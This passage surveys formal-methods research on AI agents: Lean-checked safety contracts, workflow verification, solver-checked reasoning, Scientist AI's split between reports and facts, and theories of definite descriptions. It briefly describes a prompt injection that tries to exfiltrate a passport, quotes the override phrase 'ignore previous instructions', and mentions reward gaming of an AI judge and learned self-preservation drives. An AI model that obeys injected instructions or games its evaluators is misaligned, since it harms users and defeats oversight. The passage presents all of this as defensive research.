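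Next it tries the Hotel Aurora, which is rated 8, and asks to book the first night for 900 EUR. There are no earlier bookings or commitments. Suppose the tool's model, like the paper's model of a payment tool, allows two outcomes: the record stays the same, or it gains the new entry. In the first case, the constraint is still true because it was true before. In the second, spending is at most 900 EUR, since the booking amount caps all charges, and 900 ≤ 2000. The passport has not been sent anywhere new, and the only booked hotel has a rating of 8. Lean can complete a proof like this almost automatically by splitting it into cases and doing the arithmetic.

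Whether the Belvedere is refused depends on what x.rating(h) means for a hotel without a rating. If the language fills in 0 for missing ratings, the unrated hotel fails, but if it fills in 10, the hotel passes.

Later, a malicious e-mail leads the agent to try to send the passport to x@visa.io. The Airlock blocks the message because that address is not the consulate's, so it doesn't have to detect that the e-mail is an attack.

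A fixed rule could also protect the budget, for example by limiting each night to 600 EUR. But that rule would reject a first night at 900 EUR followed by two at 500, although the total is only 1900. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, given the same models and the same view, every call a safe rule admits also meets the obligation. The obligation is therefore at least as permissive as any safe rule, but it requires the agent to find the proofs.

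### What the theorems assume

The paper's guarantees depend on seven assumptions:

| Assumption | What must be true |
|---|---|
| A1, sound checking | If the checker accepts a proof, the statement is true. |
| A2, coverage | The tool models include every state that a permitted call can really pass through. |
| A3, initialisation and control | The Airlock's own routine starts the contract only in a state that satisfies C, and keeps C true between calls. |
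| A4, execution integrity | The Airlock follows its algorithm and runs exactly the call that the proof was about. |
| A5, fidelity | The record remains a correct description of the world. |
| A6, adequacy | If the record satisfies C, the world it describes is safe, and if it satisfies the goal, the intended outcome is real. |
| A7, isolation | The agent can affect the system only through calls that the Airlock runs. |

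Theorem 1 states that under A1 to A4, C is true at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever requests and proofs the agent sends. The proof is by induction over calls and control steps. If a call or control step starts in a state that satisfies C, every state in its model satisfies C. This follows from the agent's proof for a call and from A3 for a control step. By A2, the model includes the real states, so they satisfy C too, and the next call or control step also starts in a state that satisfies C.

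By Theorem 2, a contract of this kind ends in at most one of three ways under the same assumptions: it never starts, the Airlock pays out from a state in which the goal was true, or the Airlock terminates it because a condition such as the deadline applies.

Theorem 3 adds A5 and A6 and shows that the world itself, not only the record, is safe as the contract defines safety. Theorem 5 adds A7 and extends the results to every agent, including a hostile one. With isolation, engineers need to establish A2 and A5 only for the tools running without the agent.

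In temporal logic terms, these results provide "always C" but not "eventually Goal". For example, an agent that never finds a proof will never book a hotel. Deadlines are a partial exception, because C can require settlement or termination to begin by a given time.

Keeping C true can require planning ahead, because the world continues to change while the agent is thinking. In another of the paper's examples, an agent runs cloud computing jobs under the constraint b + rh ≤ B, where b is the bill so far, r the fastest rate at which it can grow, h the time needed to stop the jobs and B the budget. Suppose the budget is 100 EUR, the jobs cost up to 2 EUR a minute, and stopping them takes five minutes. The bill must then be at most 90 EUR when the shutdown begins. If the Airlock checks once a minute, it has to intervene at the first check that finds the bill above 88 EUR.

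Ciliberto and colleagues provide definitions and checked proofs in Lean 4, with the assumptions stated explicitly. They describe this code in one paragraph and do not list the theorems it covers. Code of this kind cannot show that a particular payment service satisfies A2.

The paper also does not measure whether agents can find the proofs in time, what the whole arrangement would cost, or whether people can write contracts that express what they want. It notes that a contract could require a flight and a hotel without requiring the dates to match. It suggests AI "formalizers" that would draft contracts and search for such cases, but does not evaluate them. The theory so far covers one agent under one contract. The design is careful and has strong conditional guarantees, but nobody knows yet how much useful work an agent would get done under it.

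### Agent workflows in Lean

Lean4Agent has a more modest aim and reports measurements. It checks workflows, which are written plans that divide an agent's task into steps. Its first layer checks the structure, for example that every variable is set before a step reads it. The second layer gives each step preconditions and postconditions, and checks that earlier steps establish what later steps need. The third examines a finished run to find the step that went wrong.

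The second layer relies on an assumption called LLMExec, which states that if a step's preconditions are true, the language model *can* produce a result that satisfies the postconditions. A model that can succeed may still fail on a given run, so Wang and colleagues claim only that a workflow that passes is self-contained. A language model also writes the preconditions and postconditions from the English instructions, so the Lean check can miss errors in them.

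They tested the system with five language models on 50 hard software-engineering problems and 100 questions about AI papers. Workflows that passed verification did better than those that failed by 14.80 per cent on the first set and 9.07 per cent on the second. The verdict is therefore informative about a workflow's quality, but the two groups contained different workflows, so the gap may partly reflect better planning in general. A companion method, which revises a workflow after a failed run, added another 7.47 per cent on the software problems. That figure does not isolate Lean's contribution, because the method also uses error messages from the software's tests and tries the same problem again.

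Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, turn such checks into rewards for training. Each stage of a task earns 1 if the whole task succeeds and −1 if it fails. Meeting the stage's postcondition adds to this reward and missing it subtracts, by 0.5 when the task succeeds and 0.2 when it fails. A failed stage in a successful run earns 0.5, and a good stage in a failed run earns −0.8, so meeting the stage conditions cannot make up for failing the task. The agent is also penalised for tricks such as repeating the same test command to get a better assessment from the AI judge used for some stages. Their larger model, LAR-27B, scored 77.3 per cent on TerminalBench-2.1, a test of work at a computer's command line. Over three benchmarks, their models beat the base models by 9.89 per cent on average.

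### A language can contain a logic without its algorithms

The case for a single expressive language is that the others fit inside it. For temporal logic, two lines of Lean are enough to show this:

```
def Always     (P : State → Prop) (t : Nat → State) := ∀ i, P (t i)
def Eventually (P : State → Prop) (t : Nat → State) := ∃ i, P (t i)
```

Prop is Lean's type of statements, P is a property of states, and t is an infinite trace, which gives a state for each number i. The definitions agree with those of G and F at state 0. P can now be any property that Lean can express, including one that compares the contents of two files. Lean can just as easily express the formulas that solvers handle well, such as simple arithmetic and combinations of true-or-false variables.

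But defining a logic such as LTL in Lean does not provide the algorithms that work on its formulas. A program can decide whether two LTL formulas are equivalent by turning them into automata, but in Lean, somebody has to find a proof that they are equivalent. A Lean user can make the process automatic again by writing the algorithm in Lean and proving it correct, or by calling an outside solver whose answers Lean can check. Either way, it works only on formulas that stay within the original logic. A property that compares the contents of two files usually doesn't, so these methods tend not to work on the formulas that people need Lean to express.

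In Lean4Agent, Lean evaluates the properties that it can decide directly, Python programs check others, such as whether a web address responds, and a language model judges those stated only in English. Writing all three kinds in Lean is convenient, but it doesn't make the language model's judgments more reliable.

### The case against types

Some specialists think that a specification language should have no types. Leslie Lamport, the creator of TLA+, argued this in *Types Considered Harmful* (Lamport, 1994), a draft circulated on a mailing list. He later summarised his argument as being that types are good for programming languages but a bad way to formalise mathematics, and that specification should be mathematics. In 1999, he and Lawrence Paulson, the creator of the proof assistant Isabelle, published a fuller and more balanced version. The journal's editors introduced it as a polemic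 on what they considered a matter of taste or experience.

Lamport and Paulson, in *Should Your Specification Language Be Typed?*, propose ordinary set theory instead. The specification of the encryption function would contain the formula ∀x ∈ File ∃y ∈ File (CopyOf(y, x) ∧ Encrypted(y)), in which File is just a set. The expression encrypt(3) is allowed and has some value, but that value is unknown and doesn't matter. They compare banning such expressions to changing English grammar so that "Rocks are carnivores" is no longer a sentence.

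Lamport and Paulson give the example of an array A whose positions are natural numbers. In ordinary logic, A[i − j] = A[i − j] is true even when i − j is negative, because everything equals itself. In one typed textbook logic, the formula is not legal, and neither is "if i − j ≥ 0, then A[i − j] = A[i − j]", although the condition rules out the problem. Dependent types can handle this case because they treat an "if" statement as a function type. The second half can then use the proof of the first half, and reading from an array can require a proof that the position is not negative. This solution requires extra machinery, which Lamport and Paulson also object to. They grant that constructive type theories, the family to which dependent types belong, may be expressive enough for almost any specification, but call them "extremely complicated".

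Lamport and Paulson also concede that types have benefits. Careful reasoning about a specification easily reveals the errors that a type checker catches, but people seldom verify large specifications, so a type checker can catch errors that would otherwise remain. Types may also reduce the human effort in computer-assisted proofs. Lamport and Paulson therefore suggest adding optional type annotations to an untyped language.

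*Re: Types Considered Harmful*, a reply to the 1994 draft, had already made a practical case for types. Its author had taught the specification language Z with and without a type checker. Students without one would hand in anything with enough impressive symbols, while students with one went over their work until it was "pretty good". This is one teacher's impression, but someone who asks a language model for a specification and gets back a page of plausible notation is in a similar position to that teacher.

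If an AI system writes the proofs, the complexity of dependent type theory is less of a burden on people, and the kernel can check them. But a person still has to read the specification, and a type checker is of limited help there. If the travel contract had a budget of 20,000 EUR where the family meant 2,000, it would still type-check.

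## How are factual claims and reports written formally?

So far the proposition Reported has stood for the whole event of sending the message that the backup is encrypted. It has no parts, so no formula can connect the message to the file it is about. To make that connection, a specification needs separate places for the speaker, the content and the time:

- Factual claim: Encrypted(b)
- Report: Said(a, "Encrypted(b)", t)

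Here a is the office agent and t is a time. The quotation marks form a name for the sentence inside them, because the arguments of a predicate must name objects. The two formulas license different inferences:

| Premise | What follows | What does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted(b) | Something is encrypted. If b = c, then Encrypted(c). | Anyone has said so. |
| Said(a, "Encrypted(b)", t) | Someone said "Encrypted(b)" at t. | Encrypted(b). Nor does Said(a, "Encrypted(c)", t), even if b = c. |

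Encrypted(b) and ¬Encrypted(b) cannot both be true, but the agent can report that b is encrypted while an auditor reports that it isn't.

In Lean, the content of a report has to be a piece of syntax, such as a string or a formula stored as data, with a separate definition of when it is true. Lean has an axiom that makes any two statements equal if each implies the other, so all true statements are equal. If Said applied directly to a statement, without quotation marks, an agent that said one true thing at t would have said every true thing at t.

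*Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) gives all communicative acts a single form. Acts can differ in content and in force, which is roughly whether the speaker is asserting, asking or commanding. A separate group of variables represents facts that the speaker's decision doesn't influence, such as where a person is.

"Said" is weaker than "asserted". Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have a descriptive function and others can sanction it. In their view, language models trained only to predict text fail the first requirement, and models further trained for correctness may meet it but still fail the second. The formula with Said requires only that a message with that content was sent, so it can be checked against a log whether or not Butlin and Viebahn are right about assertion.

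### Belief, knowledge and sincerity

Whether a false report is a lie or a mistake depends on what the speaker believed. Epistemic logic has two operators for this: B_a φ means that a believes φ, and K_a φ means that a knows φ. The usual definitions refer to a set of possible situations. K_a φ is true if φ is true in every situation that a's information leaves open, and B_a φ is true if φ is true in every situation that a takes to be possible. One principle separates them:

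K_a φ → φ

Anything an agent knows is true, because correct information never rules out the actual situation. An agent's beliefs can be false, since it may have dismissed that situation.

Suppose the agent uploads b with the encryption option on, and its log looks the same whether the storage service applies the option or ignores it. The agent does not know that b is encrypted, even if it is, because it cannot rule out that the service ignored the option. If the agent dismisses that possibility anyway, it believes Encrypted(b) in both cases, and the belief is false if the service ignored the option.

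Two kinds of good report can now be defined, with everything evaluated at time t:

- Truthful: Said(a, "φ", t) ∧ φ
- Sincere: Said(a, "φ", t) ∧ B_a φ

An agent that trusts a faulty service makes a sincere report that isn't truthful. An agent that believes a file is unencrypted but reports that it is encrypted is insincere, even if the file is in fact encrypted.

Truthfulness can be written as the constraint G (Reported → Encrypted(b)) on a run, and sincerity as G (Reported → B_a Encrypted(b)). A program that can test the file can check truthfulness. Sincerity is harder to check because there is no agreed way to determine what a language model believes. The definition of belief is also idealised, since it implies that an agent that believes the axioms of arithmetic believes every theorem that follows from them, which is true of no person or language model.

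### Scientist AI: reports as evidence

The difference between a claim and a report is central to Scientist AI, a proposal for training AI systems. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that estimates how probable statements are without pursuing goals of its own. Its main component, the Predictor, takes a context x and a statement y and returns a number Q(y | x). This number should approximate a Bayesian posterior, the probability obtained by starting with a broad prior distribution over ways the world might work and updating it on a fixed set of data.

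Ordinary language models learn to continue text that people wrote. Bengio and colleagues worry that such models also learn to imitate human drives, such as self-preservation. Their remedy is "epistemic contextualization", which converts the training data into records of exactly two kinds, marked by different syntax:

- A factual observation is a directly measured value, the output of a computation that somebody has run, or a proven statement.
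- A communication act records that a named agent uttered something, with its source, venue and time.

By default, a record describes a communication act, meaning that someone said or wrote something. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward becomes a record that its FAQ stated this in 2025. "Hello!" is neither true nor false, but the record "Yoshua Bengio said 'Hello!'" can be true or false. An e-mail containing "ignore previous instructions" becomes a record that somebody wrote those words. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give some protection against prompt injection attacks.

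Factual syntax also expresses hypotheses that nobody has observed to be true or false. The Predictor estimates the probability of these hypotheses, which do not enter the data as facts. Users write their questions in factual syntax, because a question in communication syntax would only get the probability that someone would make the claim.

A rule about explanations connects the two kinds of syntax. A component called the Explainer proposes latent variables, which are unobserved statements that might account for a record. When the record is that someone asserted x, the Explainer must include "x is true" among these statements. The Predictor assigns this statement a probability, and training adjusts the Predictor according to how well its probabilities fit together with the data.

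For the office agent, suppose that 70 per cent of uploads are encrypted. The agent reports encryption after 95 per cent of the encrypted uploads, but also after 60 per cent of the others. Once it has made its report, Bayes' rule gives:

P(Encrypted(b) | report) = (0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.79

If the agent made false reports after only 5 per cent of unencrypted uploads, the probability would be about 0.98. If it sent the same message after every upload, the probability would stay at 0.70, because the message would carry no information. The records include the source so that the Predictor can learn how reliable each source is.

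Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor "honest" if its answers depend on the evidence and are unaffected by the effects those answers will have. This kind of honesty is closer to sincerity than to truthfulness, since an honest Predictor can be wrong if its data are misleading.

### What the proposal leaves open

The paper lists requirements for contextualization but gives no algorithm for it, and some cases are hard to classify. Bengio and colleagues use "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of factual syntax, although it is neither a single measurement nor a theorem. Elsewhere they say that a scientific theory someone communicates is a communication act. They allow the designers to give some scientific statements factual status, so someone has to decide which ones qualify. A wrong decision could do a lot of damage, because the Predictor treats every factual record as certain.

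Most text outside mathematics and the sciences consists of communication acts, so the Predictor would see few factual records about most subjects. Whether it can still answer factual questions about them depends on three assumptions:

- Facts explain reports better than other reports do. If a chemical compound has some property, that one fact can explain what many authors have written about it, whereas a theory without the fact must explain each text separately.
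- The Predictor understands factual syntax as intended, or at least doesn't confidently rule out the intended reading. Paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements are supposed to pin the meaning down.
- With more training, the Predictor's answers converge to the posterior on the questions that people actually ask.

Bengio and colleagues support these assumptions with informal arguments and say that anyone who builds the system should test them. One test would use pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about what someone said.

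They also answer several objections, including that contextualization takes sides in philosophy by assuming either that moral claims can be true or false or that they cannot. They reply that "A said 'torture is wrong'" is true or false on any view. This limits their accuracy argument to claims with a definite truth value, and they do not promise that the system would find moral truths.

Another objection is that a prediction can change what it predicts. Suppose the Predictor publishes a probability q that the company's server will be overloaded tonight, and staff postpone their uploads in response, which makes the real probability 0.8 − 0.6q. A forecast of 0.8 would be wrong because it would lower the risk to 0.32. Only q = 0.5 remains correct after publication. Other cases may have several such values, or none. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of which value to publish to separate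 code with explicit criteria that people can audit. Training never rewards or penalizes the Predictor for the effects of its published answers, so it does not directly push the Predictor to steer events. The Predictor could still become dangerous by accident. The paper proves an upper limit on the probability that this happens, but the limit depends on two quantities that nobody can compute directly: how rare dangerous Predictors are among equally accurate ones before training, and how much training increases their share.

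The most difficult objection concerns "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows when people cannot check the answer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a drone whose operators see its camera and laser readings but not the objects that cause them. Developers cannot give direct feedback on answers about things they cannot observe, so the training objective cannot depend directly on those things.

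The same problem affects the variable "x is true". A Predictor might learn to treat it as "a well-informed person would say x", which fits most of the same records. Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor not to learn this reading, because it is more complicated and should fit the rest of the evidence less well. They concede that their solution is only partial, since a network may also contain knowledge that its outputs never express. On subjects where experts are nearly always right, or where nobody has independent measurements, the data would hardly distinguish the two readings. The result would then depend on which reading is simpler for the network to represent, and that is an empirical question.

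### Consistent, derivable or true

Scientist AI would attach a probability to a claim. Other methods test whether a system should make the claim at all, and a pass can mean quite different things. Suppose the office agent's sources supply two premises:

- ∀x (Option(x) → Encrypted(x)): every file uploaded with the encryption option on is encrypted.
- Option(b): b is such an upload.

The claim ¬Exposed(b) is consistent with these premises, meaning all three can be true together, but it doesn't follow from them. Encrypted(b) does follow, but it is false if the service ignored the option.

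A solver, a program that searches for structures satisfying a set of formulas, can test both relations. To test whether Encrypted(b) follows from the premises, it adds ¬Encrypted(b) to them. If it proves that no structure makes all of these formulas true, the claim is derivable.

In *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) train language models to write arguments in which every step passes this test. Each step lists the statements it relies on, its conclusion and the rule of inference it uses. Later steps may rely on a conclusion only after the solver has accepted it. In one of their examples, a model concludes that Alex has no access because Alex isn't a manager. But engineers also have access, and Alex is an engineer.

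These are results before and after training, in per cent. The first two rows are for two models on the benchmark ProverQA, and the last two show how well the training carried over to other benchmarks:

| Test | Correct answers | Steps that follow from their premises | Steps that also apply the stated rule correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.3 → 54.0 | 50.1 → 54.7 | 9.2 → 23.0 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 71.8 → 89.3 | 82.6 → 95.0 | 52.5 → 87.3 |
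| FOLIO | 88.9 → 90.9 | 64.5 → 82.6 | 38.9 → 59.7 |
| ProofWriter | 80.9 → 94.9 | 77.1 → 97.6 | 51.8 → 85.5 |

The untrained model answered correctly almost 90% of the time on FOLIO, but more than a third of its steps did not follow logically. A correct conclusion is therefore poor evidence that the argument for it is valid. These figures exclude errors in translating English into logic because the problems supply every premise in both.

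### When the sources contradict each other

The solver test fails when sources contradict each other. If one source contains Encrypted(b) and another contains ¬Encrypted(b), no structure makes both true, so every claim passes, even one unrelated to either source. Anyone who uses the test on several sources should first have the solver check that the sources are consistent.

Paraconsistent logics avoid the problem by changing the rules so that a contradiction no longer implies everything. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2025) combines such a logic with a language model, which serves as the interpretation in a structure. For each atomic claim, a program asks the model separately whether it can verify the claim and whether it can refute it. The model may do one, both or neither. In the paper's example, the model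 could neither verify nor refute that the discovery of America occurred in 1492, because people disagree about who discovered it.

Allen and colleagues prove that the logic's rules remain sound and complete when a language model supplies the truth values. The model might answer differently the next time, so the program stores the truth value it gives each claim and reuses it. The theorem guarantees that the reasoning adds no errors, but not that the model's answers are accurate, because the rules are sound for every interpretation, including one that gets every fact wrong.

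They measured that accuracy separately, on 400 question-and-answer pairs from each of two benchmarks, GPQA and SimpleQA. The larger models were Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have since overtaken. Their macro F1 scores, where 1 is perfect, averaged 0.70 and 0.74 with the two-question method, and 0.63 and 0.66 when they only had to judge each answer true or false. However, the two-question method gave a definite verdict on only about 59 per cent of the pairs, and the score excludes the rest, so some of the improvement may come from skipping difficult cases. The models both verified and refuted about 30 per cent of the claims. Nobody has yet built the complete reasoning system, so these results concern single claims only.

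### Evidence in the trace

For an agent at work, Barke and Murali suggest a condition that they call grounded belief. An agent may act on a belief only if the belief is derivable from its observable history, such as its context, its memory or the outputs of its tools. Sending a report is an action, so the condition applies to reports too. If E_t is the set of statements that the trace supports at time t, it becomes:

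Said(a, "φ", t) → E_t ⊢ φ

A monitor can check this without access to the agent's beliefs, as long as the evidence is in a form the monitor can reason about. For instance, if a customer wants a keyboard with "clicky switches", an earlier tool response must have established that the product has them. Evidence also expires, so a calendar agent that checked someone's availability early in a long conversation should check again before it books the meeting.

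Barke and Murali add two conditions that they describe as speculative. An agent should not keep acting on a belief after later evidence has contradicted it. And two agents should not commit to a joint plan p unless each knows the plan and knows that the other knows it:

K_a p ∧ K_c p ∧ K_a K_c p ∧ K_c K_a p

They point to epistemic logics for such conditions but do not work out a system of axioms.

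What the monitor can derive depends heavily on what goes into E_t. If the storage service replies that b is encrypted, the trace supports the report Said(service, "Encrypted(b)", t). To derive Encrypted(b), the monitor needs a further premise that the service's replies are true. This premise is an environment assertion in Jackson's sense. Writing it down shows the reader what the agent's report relies on, but an agent with bad sources can still pass the check with a false claim.

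### No certificate, no verdict

Jülich (2026), in *Upholding Epistemic Agency*, proposes a rule for high-stakes uses, such as a chatbot that answers political questions. The system must give each claim φ one of three statuses:

- Asserted: the system can produce a certificate for φ.
- Denied: the system can produce a certificate for ¬φ.
- Undetermined: it can produce neither.

A certificate is evidence that the public can inspect and challenge, such as a set of cited records and a computation that others can audit. The idea comes from the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, who held that a mathematical statement is true only if there is a construction that proves it. Failing to find a certificate for φ does not count as a certificate for ¬φ. A model that has no certificate must answer "Undetermined", even if it is 99 per cent sure.

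Jülich also proves a lemma that explains why two statuses are too few. If a system had to assert or deny every claim within its scope, and never did so without a correct certificate, it would be a decision procedure for those claims. No such procedure exists for undecidable questions, such as whether an arbitrary program halts. A system that has to answer all of these questions with "yes" or "no" must therefore sometimes answer without a valid certificate.

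For Encrypted(b), a certificate might consist of a fingerprint of the file and the log of a program that tried and failed to read it without the key. The system's operators declare in advance what standard this evidence must meet. The statuses describe the support for a claim, so "Asserted" can be the correct status for a false claim. If a security researcher later shows that anyone could have read the file all along, the status changes to "Denied", although the file has not changed.

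## What does "the" mean in a formal sentence?

The formula Encrypted(b) is about whatever file occupies a fixed place on the server. The office agent's message, "The backup is encrypted", uses a description instead of a name. A definite description is a phrase of the form "the F" that is meant to pick out exactly one thing. Logicians call it proper if exactly one F exists, and improper if there is none or more than one. The main theories differ mainly over improper descriptions.

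### Russell's analysis

Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, replaced "the F is G" with a formula that contains no description at all. In modern notation it is:

∃x (Fx ∧ ∀y (Fy → y = x) ∧ Gx)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptions* (2004) separates "The F is G" into three claims: there is an F, at most one thing is F, and something that is F is G.

In the structure with three files, Backup applied to monday.db and tuesday.db, and Encrypted applied only to monday.db. "The backup is encrypted" is false there, because whichever backup x is, the other violates the second claim. Deleting tuesday.db would make the sentence true.

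No part of Russell's formula corresponds to "the backup". He concluded that a description has no meaning by itself, although every sentence containing it has a meaning. So we never have to ask what "the backup" stands for when there is no backup. Russell admitted that his analysis "may seem a somewhat incredible interpretation". He also knew that people say "the son of So-and-so" even when So-and-so has several sons, but thought "a son" would be more correct.

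He applied the same analysis to mathematical notation. The expression m − n is short for "the number which, added to n, gives m". If only natural numbers are available, 3 − 5 describes no number, so every simple statement about 3 − 5 is false, even 3 − 5 = 3 − 5. Lamport and Paulson, by contrast, accept such equations because everything equals itself.

### Two places for "not"

The scope of an expression is the part of a formula that it governs. "The F is not G" is ambiguous because either the description or the "not" can have the wider scope:

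- Wide-scope description: ∃x (Fx ∧ ∀y (Fy → y = x) ∧ ¬Gx). There is exactly one F, and it is not G.
- Narrow-scope description: ¬∃x (Fx ∧ ∀y (Fy → y = x) ∧ Gx). It is not the case that there is exactly one F and it is G.

Russell called these the primary and secondary occurrences of the description. The two readings differ in truth value exactly when there is no unique F. If exactly one thing, d, is F, then only d can serve as x, so both formulas are true if and only if d is not G. If there is no unique F, nothing can serve as x in either formula, so the wide-scope formula is false, while the narrow-scope formula is true because it negates a false statement.

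Russell used this to solve a puzzle about the present King of France. By the law of excluded middle, he must be either bald or not bald, yet he is neither among the things that are bald nor among the things that aren't. On Russell's analysis, "The King of France is bald" is false, and its denial, the narrow-scope reading of "The King of France is not bald", is true. The law therefore holds even though France has no king.

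On the narrow-scope reading, "The backup is not exposed" is true if there is no backup. It is also true if there are two backups and both are on a public server.

Verbs such as "think" and "wish to know" create the same ambiguity. In one of Russell's examples, a guest tells a touchy yacht owner, "I thought your yacht was larger than it is", and the owner replies, "No, my yacht is not larger than it is". The guest means that the yacht's size is less than he had expected, but the owner takes him to have thought that the yacht's size was greater than itself.

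### Marking scope in the notation

Many logicians write "the F" as ιxFx, where the Greek letter iota plays the part of "the". The formula ¬G(ιxFx) doesn't show which reading the author intended. Whitehead and Russell solved this in *Principia Mathematica* (1910) by putting a copy of the description in square brackets in front of the part it governs. A more recent notation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the philosopher Stephen Neale, treats "the" as a quantifier like "every":

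- Wide: [the x: Fx] ¬Gx
- Narrow: ¬[the x: Fx] Gx

Predicate abstraction achieves the same with a symbol that turns a formula into a property. The expression λx.¬Gx stands for the property of not being G. One can then either apply this property to the F, or deny that the F has the property G:

- Wide: (λx.¬Gx)(ιxFx)
- Narrow: ¬(λx.Gx)(ιxFx)

Melvin Fitting and Richard Mendelsohn use this device in modal logic, the logic of "necessarily" and "possibly". Kürbis (2026), in *Tableaux Rules for Theories of Definite Descriptions in Positive Free Logic*, still counts their theory as essentially Russell's. The notation also works with operators such as "always", where scope matters because "the backup" may refer to different files at different times.

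### Presupposition

In "On Referring" (1950), the philosopher P. F. Strawson argued that someone who says "The King of France is wise" presupposes rather than asserts that there is a king, and that if there is no king, the utterance is neither true nor false. According to PhilPapers' *Presuppositional account of descriptions*, Gottlob Frege had partly anticipated this view.

Cohen (2008) describes the disagreement as one between entailment and presupposition. For Russell, "The F is G" entails that there is an F, so if there is none, the sentence is false. For Strawson, "The F is G" and "The F is not G" both presuppose that there is an F, so if there is none, both lack a truth value.

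Strawson's main argument is that a speaker has to succeed in referring to something before the question of truth can arise. His view fits many conversations. If a colleague asks whether the backup is encrypted and there is no backup, the natural reply is "There isn't one", because a plain "no" would suggest that an unencrypted backup exists.

Russell answered that how to use the word "false" is "purely a verbal question". Tensmeyer, in *Truth and Logical Structure in Strawson's Early Work*, accepts this but finds it unhelpful, since Russell and Strawson do seem to disagree about something substantial. In a formal language, at least, the choice matters because a false sentence has a true negation, while a sentence without a truth value doesn't. A monitor that allows an action whenever ¬φ is true could therefore act differently under the two theories.

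Some examples also favour Russell. PhilPapers mentions "The King of France is sitting in that chair", which many people would call false after looking at the chair. Strawson later accepted that his theory fits some cases better than others. For instance, "Jones spent the morning at the local swimming pool" seems simply false if there is no such pool.

Russell's best argument concerns conditionals. A king whose son may have died at sea says, "If Ferdinand is not drowned, Ferdinand is my only son." This stays true even if Ferdinand has drowned and the king has no son left, in which case "my only son" refers to nothing. If a description that refers to nothing kept every sentence containing it from being true, the conditional could not be true. Similarly, an engineer could write "If there is exactly one backup, the backup is encrypted" and expect it to be true on a server with no backups.

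Defenders of truth-value gaps can reply that a sentence may have a truth value even when one of its parts has none. Stephen Kleene defined two ways to calculate with missing values, and *Bisequent Calculi for Neutral Free Logic with Definite Descriptions* (Indrzejczak and Petrukhin, 2024) applies them to descriptions. In weak Kleene logic, an "if" formula has no value when either part has none. In strong Kleene logic, it is true whenever its first part is false, even if the second part has no value. Russell's argument therefore counts against the weak version, but in the strong version the king's sentence is true.

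Raclavský (2025), in *Two Cases of Deduction with Non-referring Descriptions*, turns Strawson's view into formal rules of proof. Each line of a proof records whether a formula is true, false or without a value, so one can prove that "The King of France is bald" has no value. He treats the meaning of a description as a computation that may produce nothing, much as 3 ÷ 0 is a meaningful expression without a result. (He also presses Alonzo Church's objection to Russell about "searching for" something that may not exist, which bears mainly on goals.)

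### Free logic

Free logic allows a term to fail to denote an existing thing, so a specification can use "the backup" as a term even when no backup exists. The quantifiers "for all" and "there is" still cover only existing things. Inferring Encrypted(t) from ∀x Encrypted(x) therefore requires a further premise that classical logic doesn't need, E!t, which means that t exists.

There are three main kinds of free logic, which differ over simple sentences with empty terms. A simple (or "atomic") sentence applies a predicate to terms without any logical words such as "not" or "if". If there is no backup, "The backup is encrypted" has these values:

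- Negative free logic: it is false, as is every simple sentence with an empty term, including "The backup is the backup".
- Positive free logic: it may be true or false, and "The backup is the backup" is true.
- Neutral free logic: it is neither true nor false.

The usual semantics for positive free logic has two domains. The inner domain contains the things that exist, and the outer domain supplies referents for empty terms. This resembles Alexius Meinong's theory that even "the round square" stands for an object. Russell objected that such an object would be both round and not round.

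Positive free logic avoids the contradiction only if it doesn't imply that the F is always F. Jaakko Hintikka's first theory of descriptions did imply this. Its axiom was that t is the F if and only if t is F and everything that is F is identical to t. Substituting "the F" for t turns the left side into "the F is the F", which is true in positive free logic, so it follows that the F is F. If F stands for "encrypted and not encrypted", this is a contradiction. Karel Lambert pointed out the problem in 1962.

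### Lambert's Law and the ladder above it

Lambert's own principle, now known as Lambert's Law, limits the claim to existing things:

∀z (ιxFx = z ↔ ∀y (Fy ↔ y = z))

Stated in English, the law is that an existing thing z is the F if and only if z is the only existing F. This determines what a proper description denotes. If no unique F exists, the law implies only that no existing thing is the F.

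Kürbis describes three theories of increasing strength that Lambert built on positive free logic.

**MFD**, the minimal free theory of definite descriptions, adds only Lambert's Law.

**FD1** also adds the principle of cancellation, ιx(x = t) = t, meaning that the thing identical to t is t. This already follows from Lambert's Law when t exists, so the axiom is needed only for empty terms. For example, if c names a file that nobody has created yet, one can prove ιx(x = c) = c in FD1 but not in MFD.

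**FD2** has a single, stronger axiom, from which both Lambert's Law and cancellation follow:

ιxFx = t ↔ ∀x (x = t ↔ ∀y (Fy ↔ y = x))

The axiom means that the F is t if and only if, for every existing thing x, x is t if and only if x is the only F. Let F be Backup and t be "the decryption key", and suppose that there is no unique backup and no decryption key. Then no existing thing is the decryption key, and no existing thing is the only backup. Both sides of the inner "if and only if" are false for every existing x, so the right side of the axiom is true. It follows that the backup is the decryption key.

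The same reasoning applies to any improper description and any empty term, so in FD2 all empty terms have the same referent. If "The backup is encrypted" is true on an empty server, then "The decryption key is encrypted" is also true when there is no key. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap held a theory of this kind, and Frege endorsed a version in some of his writings.

Frege's choice of referent could also vary with the description. According to Russell, Frege made "the King of France" denote the empty class, and "the only son" of a man with ten sons denote the class of all ten. Russell granted that this might cause no logical error but called it "plainly artificial". Several proof assistants nevertheless use default values in a similar way.

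### Where negative free logic agrees with Russell

For simple predicates, negative free logic with Lambert's Law gives "the F is G" the same truth conditions as Russell's formula. The proof has two directions:

1. Suppose that G(ιxFx) is true. A simple sentence with an empty term would be false, so the F exists. Call it a. By Lambert's Law, a is the only F. Since a is the F, and the F is G, a is G. Russell's formula is therefore true.
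2. Suppose that Russell's formula is true, so that some existing a is the only F and is G. By Lambert's Law, a is the F. Since a is G, the F is G.

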